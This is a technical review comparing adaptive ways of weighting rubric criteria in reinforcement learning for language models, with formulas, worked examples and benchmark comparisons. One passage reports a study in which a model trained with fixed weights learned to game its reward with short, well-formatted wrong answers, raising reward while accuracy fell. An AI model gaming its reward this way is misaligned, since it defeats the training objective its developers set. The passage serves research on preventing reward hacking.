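Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CompoWorld*, train an agent with 35 billion parameters on tasks that span several services, such as email and calendars. Programs check each criterion, mostly by inspecting the state in which the agent leaves the services. The weight of criterion k is

wₖ = λ + 1 − pₖ

where pₖ is its pass rate in a group of eight attempts and λ = 0.01 keeps every weight above zero. This is the formula of *Focal Reward* with γ = 1, equal base weights and a plain average over the group. *InfraBench* (2026) uses the same form with a floor of 0.1, but to score a benchmark, and it calculates the weights once and then freezes them.

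The table shows the two rules applied to the group of five answers. The last two columns give the summed advantages of the answers that meet each criterion.

| Weights | Ratio of C to D | Answer 1 | Answers 2–4, each | Answer 5 | Total for C | Total for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +2.00 | +1.50 | +0.50 |
| Additive, λ = 0.01 | 2.9 | +0.77 | −0.79 | +1.59 | +2.37 | −0.77 |
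| Squared shortfall, γ = 2 | 9 | +1.10 | −0.81 | +1.34 | +2.44 | −1.10 |

Answer 5 ranks first under all three rules, but answer 1 nearly catches up as the ratio grows, even though it never explains when to seek urgent care. The steeper rule raises the total for C only slightly, from +2.37 to +2.44, and makes the total for D clearly worse. Most of the benefit in this group therefore comes from a modest change in the weights.

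With a fixed weight, a pass/fail criterion has the most influence at a pass rate of 50%. Multiplying the weight by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the pass rate, moves the peak to a pass rate of 1/(2(γ + 1)), which is 25% for the additive rule, ignoring λ, and about 17% for γ = 2. These rules therefore concentrate the update on criteria that the policy meets occasionally. For any γ, influence still falls to zero as the pass rate does. Other schemes, such as a baseline in *RuACT* (2026), multiply the weight by a factor that is largest at a pass rate of 50%.

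### The one comparison in CompoWorld

Yang and colleagues adopted the rule because their agent earned plenty of partial credit without finishing tasks. Even after training, it averaged about 73% partial credit on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, but fully completed only 32% of the tasks.

One published comparison gives smoothed evaluation-set scores for reinforcement learning with and without the reweighting. The reweighted run started lower, at about 0.63 against 0.68 for the other run, and moved ahead around step 50. It reached about 0.75 against 0.70 near step 110, and 0.76 against 0.67 at step 140.

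Both runs presumably started from the same fine-tuned model, so the initial gap of 0.05 needs an explanation. If it is noise, the lead near step 110 is no larger than the noise. If the two curves weight the criteria differently, their heights aren't directly comparable. The lead did last for the rest of training, which is mildly encouraging.

Reinforcement learning added only 1.2 points of the 9.17-point average gain across eight benchmarks, and *CompoWorld* attributes most of the improvement to the supervised fine-tuning that came first. The paper reports no benchmark scores for reinforcement learning with equal weights, so the share of the 1.2 points that came from reweighting is unknown.

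### Benchmark results against fixed weights

The evidence in *Focal Reward* is much broader. The experiments used three models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each model and method, one run trained on 10,000 general prompts and another on 10,000 science prompts. All runs used GSPO, a close relative of GRPO, and the judge was always Qwen3-80B-A3B-Instruct. The base weights were either equal or chosen by GPT-4o for each prompt.

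The general models were tested on four benchmarks of open-ended writing and conversation: AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard, WritingBench and EQ-Bench 3. The science models were tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and HealthBench. The table gives the averages over all six.

| Model | Untrained | Equal weights, fixed | Equal weights, adaptive | GPT-4o weights, fixed | GPT-4o weights, adaptive |
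|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.82 | 43.49 | 45.68 | 43.25 | 45.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.98 | 58.01 | 60.02 | 58.64 | 59.96 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.42 | 65.47 | 67.91 | 66.36 | 68.86 |

The better adaptive version beats the best fixed scheme by 2.19, 1.38 and 2.50 points on the three models. Training with fixed weights had already gained 8.7 to 11.9 points over the untrained models, so adaptation adds roughly a fifth to that. More than half of the largest model's 2.50-point gain comes from Arena-Hard, where its score rose from 80.21 to 88.69. Its gain on the other five benchmarks averages 1.30 points.

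The experiments also tested a scheme that puts the weight on an answer's lowest-scoring criterion. It averaged between 2.9 and 5.1 points below the best fixed weights, so emphasizing weaknesses more is not always better.

The paper reports that its method wins "all 18 model-benchmark comparisons" (three models on six benchmarks). This is accurate for the version with GPT-4o's base weights. The version with equal base weights wins 17, losing only on Arena-Hard with Qwen3-8B, where it scores 59.83, compared with 60.12 for fixed equal weights and 60.23 for fixed GPT-4o weights.

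The 18 comparisons are not independent, because each model's six scores come from two training runs. For a given choice of base weights, there are only six pairs of runs. If adaptation made no difference, the adaptive run would do better in all six pairs about once in 64 times. That is decent evidence of some benefit, but it gives little indication of the size. The benchmark scores are averages of repeated evaluations, which reduces noise from the graders. Repeating all the training runs with different random seeds was too expensive, so differences of a point or two could partly reflect luck in training.

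### How independent the benchmarks are

The benchmarks use different prompts from the training data, and their scores do not depend on the training rubrics. But five of the six use a language model as grader, and *Focal Reward* does not name the graders. If they favor the same kinds of answers as the training judge, some of the gain may come from fitting those preferences. HealthBench is closest in form to the training task because it also grades answers against a rubric for each conversation, although physicians wrote its criteria.

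GPQA Diamond is the cleanest test because its questions have known answers, and it shows the smallest average gain. The three models score 1.08, 0.90 and 0.85 points higher than with the best fixed scheme. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so each gain is about two more correct answers.

### Where the improvement went

To see whether the method improves the criteria it targets, the paper sorts criteria by the untrained models' average scores, counting those below 5 as hard and those above 8.5 as easy. The table compares pass rates and average answer lengths after training with fixed and with adaptive weights.

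| Training data and model | Hard criteria, fixed → adaptive | Easy criteria, fixed → adaptive | Length, untrained | Length, fixed → adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.2% → 47.4% | 88.6% → 88.2% | 463 | 1,351 → 1,083 |
| General, Qwen3-8B | 35.9% → 42.6% | 87.9% → 87.6% | 658 | 2,446 → 1,806 |
| General, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.4% → 34.5% | 88.1% → 87.8% | 681 | 3,473 → 2,348 |
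| Science, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% → 49.4% | 89.3% → 90.1% | 647 | 3,439 → 2,836 |
| Science, Qwen3-8B | 41.6% → 49.2% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 1,055 | 4,992 → 4,131 |
| Science, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38.4% → 47.5% | 88.7% → 89.2% | 1,020 | 6,120 → 5,000 |

Hard criteria improved by 5 to 10 percentage points, while easy ones changed by less than one point in either direction. The method is meant to produce this pattern, and it is probably the most convincing result in the paper. However, most criteria were already close to full marks, so the average score over all criteria rose by only 0.01 to 0.04 out of 10. The criteria also come from the training prompts, so these figures measure success on the training objective and don't show that the improvement carries over to new rubrics.

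Answers were 17–32% shorter than with fixed weights, but still two to five times as long as those of the untrained models. They may be shorter because extra length mainly helps on broad criteria such as detail and completeness. Scores on these criteria level off early and the criteria then lose weight, so padding raises the reward less. Shorter answers also saved time. With Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the average step took 175 seconds instead of 282, even though the extra calculation added 36 milliseconds per step.

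### Which parts of the method matter

An ablation test on Qwen2.5-7B removed one part of the method at a time and measured the average score on the four general benchmarks. The full method averaged 48.62, compared with about 46.15 for fixed equal weights. The average fell to 46.70 when every answer counted equally in the saturation estimate, and to 46.04 when the trainer calculated the adaptive weights only once, at the start.

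The frozen version does no better than equal weights, which suggests that the benefit comes from adjusting the weights as the policy changes, not from a better initial set. More surprisingly, without the emphasis on better answers, the gain over fixed weights shrinks from about 2.5 points to 0.55, small enough to be noise. The additive rule in *CompoWorld* also uses a plain average without this emphasis, so the success of *Focal Reward* supports it less than their similar formulas suggest. These results come from one model and probably one training run per version.

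In a separate test of T and γ, the method outperformed fixed weights across a wide range of values. Results were stable for T between 1 and 10 and dropped slightly when T was much larger. That fits the ablation, because a very large T makes all answers count equally.

The final weights depended little on the base weights. Starting from equal weights and starting from GPT-4o's weights produced adaptive weights with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to each other, where 1 would mean identical proportions. The paper presents this as robustness, but it also means that much of the original ranking of importance disappears. *MetaRubric* therefore adds limits that keep a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.

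### Other ways to turn a shortfall into a weight

The formulas so far use only the current group of answers. With eight answers, a pass rate can only move in steps of 12.5 points, so the resulting weights are noisy. Several methods use more data. *MetaRubric* pools criteria that play the same role across prompts and multiplies their base weight by exp(τ). After each stage of training, τ changes by

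η (L − L̄)

where L is the pool's failure rate, L̄ is the average over all pools and η is a step size. A pool that keeps failing more often than average therefore gains weight at every stage, up to a cap, and keeps the extra weight until its failure rate drops below average. *JudgePanel* (2026) sets a target score for each part of the reward and smooths the weights over time. The weight depends on the distance to the target, so a part with a realistic target of 80% doesn't attract extra weight for falling short of 100%.

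Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, apply the factor (1 − s)^γ to whole objectives such as correctness, length and format, where s is the objective's average score over the batch as a fraction of the possible range. They first normalize each objective's scores within each group of answers, as GDPO does. This gives a nearly perfect objective full-sized advantages in any group where even one answer falls short, so the discount has more to correct than it would if the objectives' scores were simply added together.

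The discount can change whether training reinforces or discourages an answer. Suppose an answer has a weighted advantage of +1.5 for format and −1 for correctness, and the room for improvement is 0.1 on format and 0.5 on correctness. With fixed weights, the total is +0.5, so training reinforces the answer. With γ = 1, the total is 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35, so training discourages it. The sign changes at γ ≈ 0.25.

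In mathematics tests with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, the method improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with one training run per configuration. Wang and colleagues caution that the policy can't always close the distance to the maximum score. An objective that the policy can't improve any further would keep a large weight indefinitely.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. With fixed equal weights, the model learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. On three mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy dropped from 55.92% before training to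 37.53% after.

The DRBO-inverse rule, which gives more weight to rewards with low average scores, raised this to 43.52%. That recovers about a third of the loss but still leaves the model much worse than before training. One likely reason is that correct answers had become rare. At 9% accuracy, if all problems are equally hard, 47% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct one, and a larger weight on accuracy has no effect in those groups.

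Yuan and colleagues' own method, AMRP, reached 60.72%. It multiplies three factors, which grow when a reward lags behind the average of the others, when it varies a lot relative to its mean, and when it has stopped improving. The factor for lagging is

softplus(k(μ̄ − μᵢ))

where μᵢ is the reward's recent average, μ̄ is the mean of these averages, k is a constant and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is a smooth function that stays above zero. The higher accuracy had a price, since the format score was 70% instead of the 94% that fixed weights achieved, and the length score fell by a similar amount. With a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, fixed weights did no such damage. Accuracy rose from 8.49% to 15.87% with fixed weights, to 16.01% with DRBO-inverse and to 18.60% with AMRP.

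## Weighting by disagreement between answers instead of by failure

Failure-based rules give the most weight to criteria that no sampled answer meets, but these criteria give no training signal, as *CompoWorld* acknowledges in its derivation. A low pass rate shows that the policy needs to improve on a criterion, but not that it can learn the criterion now from its own answers.

A rival approach gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a rollout group differ. For a pass/fail criterion, this *contrast* is usually measured by the variance or standard deviation of its verdicts. The variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate.

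### The two rules side by side

The table compares the simplest version of each rule. A criterion's influence is its weight times the standard deviation of its verdicts, which measures how much the criterion can change the reward in a plain weighted sum.

| Pass rate | Failure weight, 1 − p | Contrast weight, p(1 − p) | Influence, equal weights | Influence, failure weight | Influence, contrast weight |
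|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two rules differ in effect only for criteria that the policy meets sometimes but not always. The failure weight falls steadily as the policy meets a criterion more often, so a criterion that it meets 10% of the time gets nine times the weight of one that it meets 90% of the time. The contrast weight is highest at 50% and is the same at 10% and 90%.

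In the four-answer example, one answer asks for the user's location (criterion C) and three explain when to seek urgent care (criterion D). Both criteria have a variance of 0.1875, so they get the same weight and all four answers still tie. Failure-based weights break the tie in favour of the answer that meets C.

With the fifth answer, which meets both criteria, the pass rates are 40% for C and 80% for D. Weights proportional to the standard deviation then give C 1.22 times the weight of D. The total advantage is +1.83 for the answers that meet C and +0.14 for those that meet D, compared with −0.77 for D under the additive failure rule. Contrast weighting therefore favours C only slightly here and doesn't push the policy away from D.

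### A plain sum already favours disagreement

One argument for contrast weighting is that GRPO updates are largest when half the answers to a prompt succeed, as *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) also finds. That is a good reason to sample more answers to such prompts, but a weaker reason to change the criterion weights, because a plain sum already gives evenly split criteria more influence. With equal weights, a criterion that 10% of answers meet has 60% of the influence of one that 50% meet. Multiplying each weight by p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that meet the criterion, reduces that to 22%.

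Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, propose a method that makes this overlap explicit. They normalize each reward separately within the group, as GDPO does, then weight it by its standard deviation σₖ. But normalizing had just divided by σₖ, so the two operations cancel. The resulting advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / Σₖ wₖσₖ

The numerator is the same as in ordinary GRPO with fixed weights, but the denominator is the sum of the rewards' separate standard deviations instead of the standard deviation of the total reward. This leaves the relative emphasis on different rewards within a prompt unchanged, but shrinks the prompt's update when the rewards conflict.

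In the four-answer example, GRPO gives answer 1 an advantage of +1.73 whether C's weight is 2 or 1.01. DVAO gives it +0.58 with a weight of 2 and about +0.009 with a weight of 1.01. DVAO's result seems more sensible, since the answers are almost tied in the second case.

On mathematics problems with a length limit, Jiang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% accuracy with their method and 39.0% with a plain sum. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 47.5% and 46.3%. According to their formula, these gains come from rescaling whole prompts. Their GDPO baseline scored only 13.4% on the smaller model, below the untrained model's 25.8%, so something in that comparison may have been badly tuned.

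### How POW3R computes its weights

POW3R, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, is a more cautious version of contrast weighting. It keeps a separate factor for every criterion of every prompt. Each factor starts at 1, and the trainer updates it after each pass through the training data as follows:

1. Calculate the criterion's pass rate p among the 16 sampled answers and its smoothed standard deviation, g = √(p(1 − p) + 0.0001).
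2. Divide g by the average of g over the criteria in the same category, weighted by their base weights. Call the result ρ.
3. Blend ρ equally with 1, giving 0.5 + 0.5ρ, and limit the result to between 0.67 and 1.5. This is the target.
4. Move the current factor one fifth of the way to the target.
5. Multiply the base weight by the factor, then rescale the weights within each category so that every category still supplies an equal share of the reward.

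A criterion keeps its old factor if the judge returned fewer than 12 valid verdicts. If no criterion in a category shows any contrast, every target in that category is 1.

Suppose a category has three criteria with equal base weights. The table shows one update for these criteria, then the shares they would settle at if the pass rates never changed.

| Answers that pass | g | ρ | Target | Factor after one update | Share after one update | Eventual share |
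|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 30.8% | 21.3% |
| 8 of 16 | 0.50 | 1.78 | 1.39 | 1.08 | 35.6% | 44.2% |
| 2 of 16 | 0.33 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 33.6% | 34.6% |

A dead criterion would get the same factor as the saturated one in the first row. It keeps some weight because the policy may begin to meet it later, and the factors are at least one pass out of date. The limits also prevent any factor from being more than 2.24 times another. The squared-shortfall rule in *Focal Reward* has no such limit.

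### Where a gain could come from

Because dead and saturated criteria cancel out of the update anyway, lowering their factors can help only indirectly, through the rescaling in step 5.

In the earlier example of two categories, category balancing made the mixed criterion split its category's weight with a saturated one, which halved its contribution from 0.5 to 0.25. If half the answers meet the mixed criterion, POW3R raises its contribution to 0.27 after one update and eventually to 0.34, still below the original 0.5.

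The method can also shift weight between mixed criteria in the same category, towards those with pass rates near 50%. It can do neither when a category has only one criterion for a prompt, because rescaling then cancels the factor. This must happen often in the image dataset of Tyagi and colleagues. Its prompts average 8.4 criteria across six categories, which works out at about one criterion per prompt for instruction following and 0.9 for truthfulness. Visual perception averages 2.7, so the method should be able to adjust weights there more often.

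When Tyagi and colleagues applied the method to answers from untrained policies, it moved 8–12 percentage points of weight away from dead and saturated criteria, and the spread of rewards within a prompt widened by 25–37%. GRPO divides by this spread, so a uniform widening has no effect, although they present it as a clearer signal. A change in the order or relative spacing of the answers could matter, as could breaking a tie between answers with different verdicts.

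### POW3R's training results

The table gives the average score on held-out prompts. Scores for trained models are also averaged over three runs. The category-balanced version is the right baseline because it is POW3R with every factor fixed at 1.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Plain weighted sum | Category-balanced | POW3R | POW3R's gain over balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 0.9 |
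| Images, Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 1.2 |
| Images, Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 | 2.2 |
| HealthBench, Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 0.8 |
| HealthBench, Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 1.0 |

On HealthBench, POW3R scores 3.7 to 4.7 points higher than the untrained models, but most of that gain comes from rubric training and category balancing. Adaptation adds 0.8 to 2.2 points. It helps in all six rows, which is fairly good evidence of a small benefit, although Tyagi and colleagues don't report how much the three runs differed.

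POW3R has the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons across all models and measures. Two of the other six concern the share of HealthBench answers with a perfect score, where it trails by 0.2 points with Qwen3-8B and 0.1 with Gemma, which is at most one prompt on a 500-prompt test. In the remaining four, all on outside image benchmarks, it trails by at most 0.2 points. These are HallusionBench and POPE with the smaller Qwen model, and MathVista with the other two models. Its leads over category balancing on the outside benchmarks are also small, at most 0.8 points.

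Tyagi and colleagues also report that POW3R reaches given scores in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The detailed figures cover one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the image data:

| Validation score | Plain weighted sum | Category-balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | step 249 | step 166 | step 83 |
| 46 | step 249 | step 332 | step 83 |
| 47 | step 415 | step 415 | step 166 |
| 48 | step 581 | step 581 | step 166 |
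| 49 | not reached | not reached | step 249 |
| 50 | not reached | not reached | step 249 |

The speed-up is measured against the slower baseline in each row. It ranges from 2 to 3.5 times against the faster one. They tested the models only every 83 steps, so the timings are also coarse.

The timing raises a more serious problem. The published settings use eight GPUs, one item per GPU and four accumulated batches. This gives at most 32 prompts per step, so the first pass through the 8,000 training prompts takes at least 250 steps. Until that pass ends, every factor is still 1 and POW3R's reward is the same as the category-balanced reward. Yet POW3R reaches all six of its milestones by step 249. Either the trainer updated the factors more often than the paper describes, or something other than adaptive weighting caused the early lead.

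The factors changed little in any case. Averaged over training, their standard deviation within a category was only 0.06 to 0.09, so a typical weight changed by less than a tenth. Changes that small seem unlikely to explain such a large speed-up.

### Tests by other researchers

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on four rubric datasets and compared several ways of combining verdicts. POW3R scored 74.7% of the available points on average, compared with 73.8% for ordinary GRPO. DIVA, which weights graded scores by their variance across answers, scored 73.1%. Each condition had one training run, so differences this small could be noise, but POW3R's gain of 0.9 points is consistent with the results originally reported for it.

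*RuACT* includes a reweighting baseline modelled on POW3R. The baseline improved the average score over four medical and science benchmarks by 0.2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 0.8 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, it lowered both medical scores and raised both science scores.

The outside tests therefore suggest a gain of up to about one point over ordinary GRPO, which is less than the 1.6 to 3.1 points by which POW3R beats the plain weighted sum in Tyagi and colleagues' table.

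### SAW and the coefficient of variation

He and colleagues also start from the spread of the scores, but they divide it by the average. SAW weights each reward by its *coefficient of variation*,

CVₖ = σₖ / (μₖ + δ)

where σₖ and μₖ are the reward's standard deviation and mean over the whole training batch and δ is a small constant. The weight is the reward's share of the total CV. If a reward can be zero or negative, the trainer first shifts it by its theoretical minimum. When every CV is near zero, the weights become equal. The method keeps no memory from one step to the next, and human priorities can enter as extra multipliers.

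He and colleagues describe the CV as a measure of how informative a reward currently is. But because the CV divides by the mean, it also gives more weight to low-scoring rewards. For a pass/fail reward, ignoring δ, the CV is √((1 − p)/p), which is 3 at a pass rate of 10%, 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. SAW therefore gives a reward with a 10% pass rate nine times the weight of one at 90%, the same ratio as under the simple failure rule. It gives the 10% reward three times the weight of one at 50%, compared with 1.8 times under the failure rule. In the four-answer example, calculating the CV from the group would break the tie by giving C three times the weight of D.

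Unlike a failure rule, SAW gives zero weight to a reward that no answer in the batch earns, because that reward has no spread. But a single success can give it a large weight. The tool-calling runs used batches of 512 prompts with four answers each. One success among those 2,048 answers would give a pass/fail reward a CV of about 45, compared with 1 for a reward with an even split. If that success were a grading error, nearly all the weight would go to a reward with no signal.

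Another weakness, which He and colleagues acknowledge, is that the coefficient of variation (CV) changes when a constant is added to every score. A reward that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time has a CV of 1. Adding 1 to every score lowers the CV to 0.33, although the differences between answers stay the same.

The next table compares SAW with the gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues. The tool-calling rows give benchmark accuracy, and the summarization row gives a score out of 20.

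| Task and model | GRPO | GRPO + gradient | GRPO + SAW | GDPO | GDPO + gradient | GDPO + SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3 billion | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |
| Summarization, 1.5 billion | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

SAW scores highest in every comparison, but often by a small margin. On tool calling, it beats fixed weights by 0.08 to 1.04 points. Each score averages four evaluations of the same trained model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if He and colleagues repeated the training. The summarization scores come from the same judge that supplied the training rewards, so part of the gain on summarization may reflect the judge's preferences.

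The training curves fit the intended mechanism better than the final scores do. With SAW, the format reward rises sharply once correctness levels off, and it plateaus earlier than with fixed or gradient-based weights. Correctness follows almost the same path with all three methods. But because correctness has a much wider range than format, a larger fixed weight on format might have produced some of the same speed-up.

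SAW's clearest advantage is that it adds only 0.9–2.7% to the time per step, a small fraction of what the gradient method adds. He et al. tested it only with two rewards at a time, so these runs don't show how it behaves on a rubric with ten criteria, several of them rarely met.

### Failure and contrast on the same task

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two principles. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to answer mathematics problems correctly and briefly. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across two or three training runs.

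| Method | What raises a reward's weight | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | nothing (fixed) | 33.2 ± 0.7% | 834 |
| GDPO | nothing (fixed) | 42.6 ± 1.0% | 487 |
| DVAO | contrast | 40.0 ± 2.2% | 508 |
| *Focal Reward*, adapted | failure | 45.3 ± 2.7% | 574 |
| SAW | contrast relative to the mean | 47.4 ± 1.7% | 855 |
| Wang and colleagues, γ = 0.75 | failure | 49.9 ± 2.1% | 856 |

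The three methods that favour low-scoring rewards all beat DVAO, which uses contrast alone. Length doesn't explain the ranking, because GRPO's answers are the least accurate but almost as long as SAW's. However, the gap between SAW and Wang and colleagues' method is about as large as the variation between runs, and they chose γ for this task.

The task also suits failure-based weighting. In the controlled runs with γ = 0.75, the average correctness reward was 0.53 and the average length reward was 0.92, each out of 1. Answers therefore still differed a great deal on correctness, the weaker objective. Rules based on failure and on contrast would both give more weight to correctness, and the failure rule would do so more strongly. The results provide little evidence about a criterion that the policy meets once in a hundred attempts.

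When answers rarely meet a criterion, a group of them often offers no useful comparison. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N answers contains both successes and failures as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − pᴺ, where p is the pass rate. For a group of 16, this probability is 15% at a pass rate of 1% and 81% at a pass rate of 10%.

### When to use which

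Weighting by failure is less vulnerable than weighting by disagreement when the judge wrongly fails answers, but more vulnerable when it wrongly passes them. Suppose the policy has mastered a criterion, but the judge wrongly fails 5% of the answers. A failure rule gives this criterion a tenth of the weight of one that half the answers pass, while a disagreement rule based on standard deviation gives it 44%. If the policy never meets the criterion and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the answers, the failure rule gives it 1.9 times the weight of the evenly split criterion, and the disagreement rule again gives it 44%.

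Repeated judging can help identify the noise. *RAR^2* (2026) separates variation between answers from variation in the judge's verdicts on the same answer. It removes a criterion from training only when evidence suggests the criterion is unreliable, so a noisy criterion can stay if the answers differ enough. This requires several verdicts instead of one.

Even a stable contrast between answers' rewards may not reflect their quality. *RuACT* splits saturated criteria into finer ones so that the answers get different rewards. This raised the share of answer pairs with different rewards from 66% to 89%, and the rewards' agreement with independent quality judgments from 57.7% to 60.8%. When the experimenters shuffled the finer criteria, 90% of pairs had different rewards, but agreement fell to 53.6%. A rule based only on contrast would therefore give the shuffled criteria a slightly higher score.

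Failure-based weighting works better when there are only a few objectives, their scores are reliable, their targets are realistic, and some answers already succeed. The mathematics task of Wang and colleagues meets these conditions. Contrast weighting suits long rubrics with many criteria that are currently out of reach, especially when the scheme normalizes within categories and criteria that don't distinguish between answers dilute the others. With a plain weighted sum, fixed weights already have much of the same effect.

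Contrast weighting is also preferable when the last few failures matter. If a policy avoids dangerous advice 90% of the time, the squared-shortfall rule gives that criterion 4% of the weight of one that has the same base weight but is met half the time. A rule based on standard deviation gives it 60%.

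## Criteria the model never or always satisfies

Dead and saturated criteria cancel out of the advantages whatever their weight, and *RuACT* shows that they remain common throughout training. Over 200 steps of ordinary GRPO with Qwen3-4B on medical questions, 25% of criteria were dead and 36% were saturated. Their combined share was between 59% and 61% at every checkpoint shown.

Dead and saturated criteria need different remedies. No answer shows the behaviour that a dead criterion describes, while every answer meets a saturated one, so its verdicts don't separate good examples of the behaviour from mediocre ones.

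### Hints work better than more samples

*RuACT* tested whether sampling more answers from the untrained model would produce a success on criteria that eight answers had all missed. At least one answer succeeded for 17% of these criteria with 32 independent samples and for 21% with 64.

Adding the criterion to the prompt worked far better. On 100 dead criteria, it raised the pass rate from 1.13% to 91.25%, while generic instructions raised it only to 3.38%. The model could usually produce the behaviour but hardly ever did so unprompted. If each criterion had a pass rate of 1.13%, 64 samples would contain a success about half the time. The actual figure was 21%, which suggests that a few criteria account for most of the successes and that sampling would almost never produce a success on the rest.

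### Showing the policy what it misses

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, use such hints early in training and then withdraw them. After the policy has written eight ordinary answers, the trainer gives each criterion a priority,

priority of k = wₖ × (number of answers that miss k)

A criterion with weight 5 that all eight answers miss gets 40, while one with weight 10 that three answers miss gets 30. Apart from a constant factor, this is the additive failure rule with base weights included. But here it decides which criteria to put in the prompt, and the reward keeps its original weights. The trainer then works through four steps:

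1. Add the five criteria with the highest priority to the prompt and sample eight more answers.
2. Grade these answers on the full rubric and keep those that score above the average of the ordinary ones.
3. Remove the hints from the prompt and train the policy to produce the kept answers without them. Answers with a larger lead count for more, up to a limit.
4. Train on the ordinary answers with GRPO as usual, leaving the guided answers out of the group average.

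In step 3, the loss for a token with probability p is −log(p/(p + 0.1)). A token with a probability of 1% gets 91% of the gradient it would get in ordinary imitation, and a token with a probability of 90% gets 10%. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the policy was unlikely to write. With the 14-billion-parameter model, guidance stopped after 80 steps for writing and 60 for health, around when the guided answers' lead levelled off.

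Hou and colleagues compared the method with ordinary rubric training on eight benchmarks. The average score rose from 56.19 to 57.49 for Qwen3-4B and from 67.19 to 70.52 for Qwen3-14B. The larger model gained 8.0 points on Arena-Hard and 6.0 on creative writing, but only 1.5 on HealthBench. Each score averages three evaluations of the same trained model, so the results don't show how much scores would vary between training runs.

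On two science benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 63.10 when the priority rule chose the hints, 60.46 with the five most heavily weighted criteria and 59.53 with five random ones. Keeping all the guided answers, including those that scored below the ordinary average, gave 60.44. Ordinary rubric training averaged 61.13, so poorly chosen guidance was apparently worse than none. However, scores on one of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, vary by a couple of points between evaluations.

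Some of the benefit comes from extra computation. In the writing runs with the smaller model, a guided step took 6.87 minutes and an ordinary step took 3.72. The method averaged 59.44, compared with 57.11 for ordinary training with the same number of steps and 58.22 with about the same training time. About half of the 2.3-point lead remains after matching for time. Training the ordinary version even longer didn't help, and its average fell to 57.23 after 400 steps.

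On one HealthBench question, all eight answers from the untrained policy failed a criterion requiring a medical disclaimer and advice to see an obstetrician before travelling. After 300 steps, every answer from the guided policy met it, while five of eight still failed after ordinary training. A policy can therefore begin to meet a criterion it always failed at first, even without guidance.

### Pooling criteria into capabilities

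A single prompt gives weak evidence about what a policy can do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, therefore group criteria from different science questions into six capabilities, such as causal explanation and the assessment of evidence. Their method is called Rubric-Structured RL. Before each update, the policy writes four diagnostic answers per question. The trainer combines the current score S on a capability with its past average U:

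S̃ = vS + (1 − v)U, where v = n/(n + 8)

Here n is the number of diagnostic answers with a valid verdict. With four, the current score gets a third of the weight and history gets two thirds. The shortfall is

h = max(0, (0.75 − S̃)/0.75)

and the trainer targets the capability with the largest shortfall. After the update, the new past average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest scores.

Suppose the current answers to a question score 0.30 on assessing evidence, where the past average is 0.60, and 0.45 on causal explanation, where the past average is also 0.45. The pooled scores are 0.50 and 0.45, which give shortfalls of 0.33 and 0.40. The trainer therefore picks causal explanation, although the current answers are worse at assessing evidence. A rule based only on the current group would have picked assessing evidence, perhaps because of one unlucky sample.

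If the diagnostic answers rarely or never meet the target's criteria, the policy generates four guided and four ordinary answers for training. Otherwise it generates eight ordinary ones. To guide an answer, the method compares token probabilities under a prompt that describes the capability with those under a neutral prompt, and slightly favours tokens that the description makes more likely. Importance weights correct for the altered sampling.

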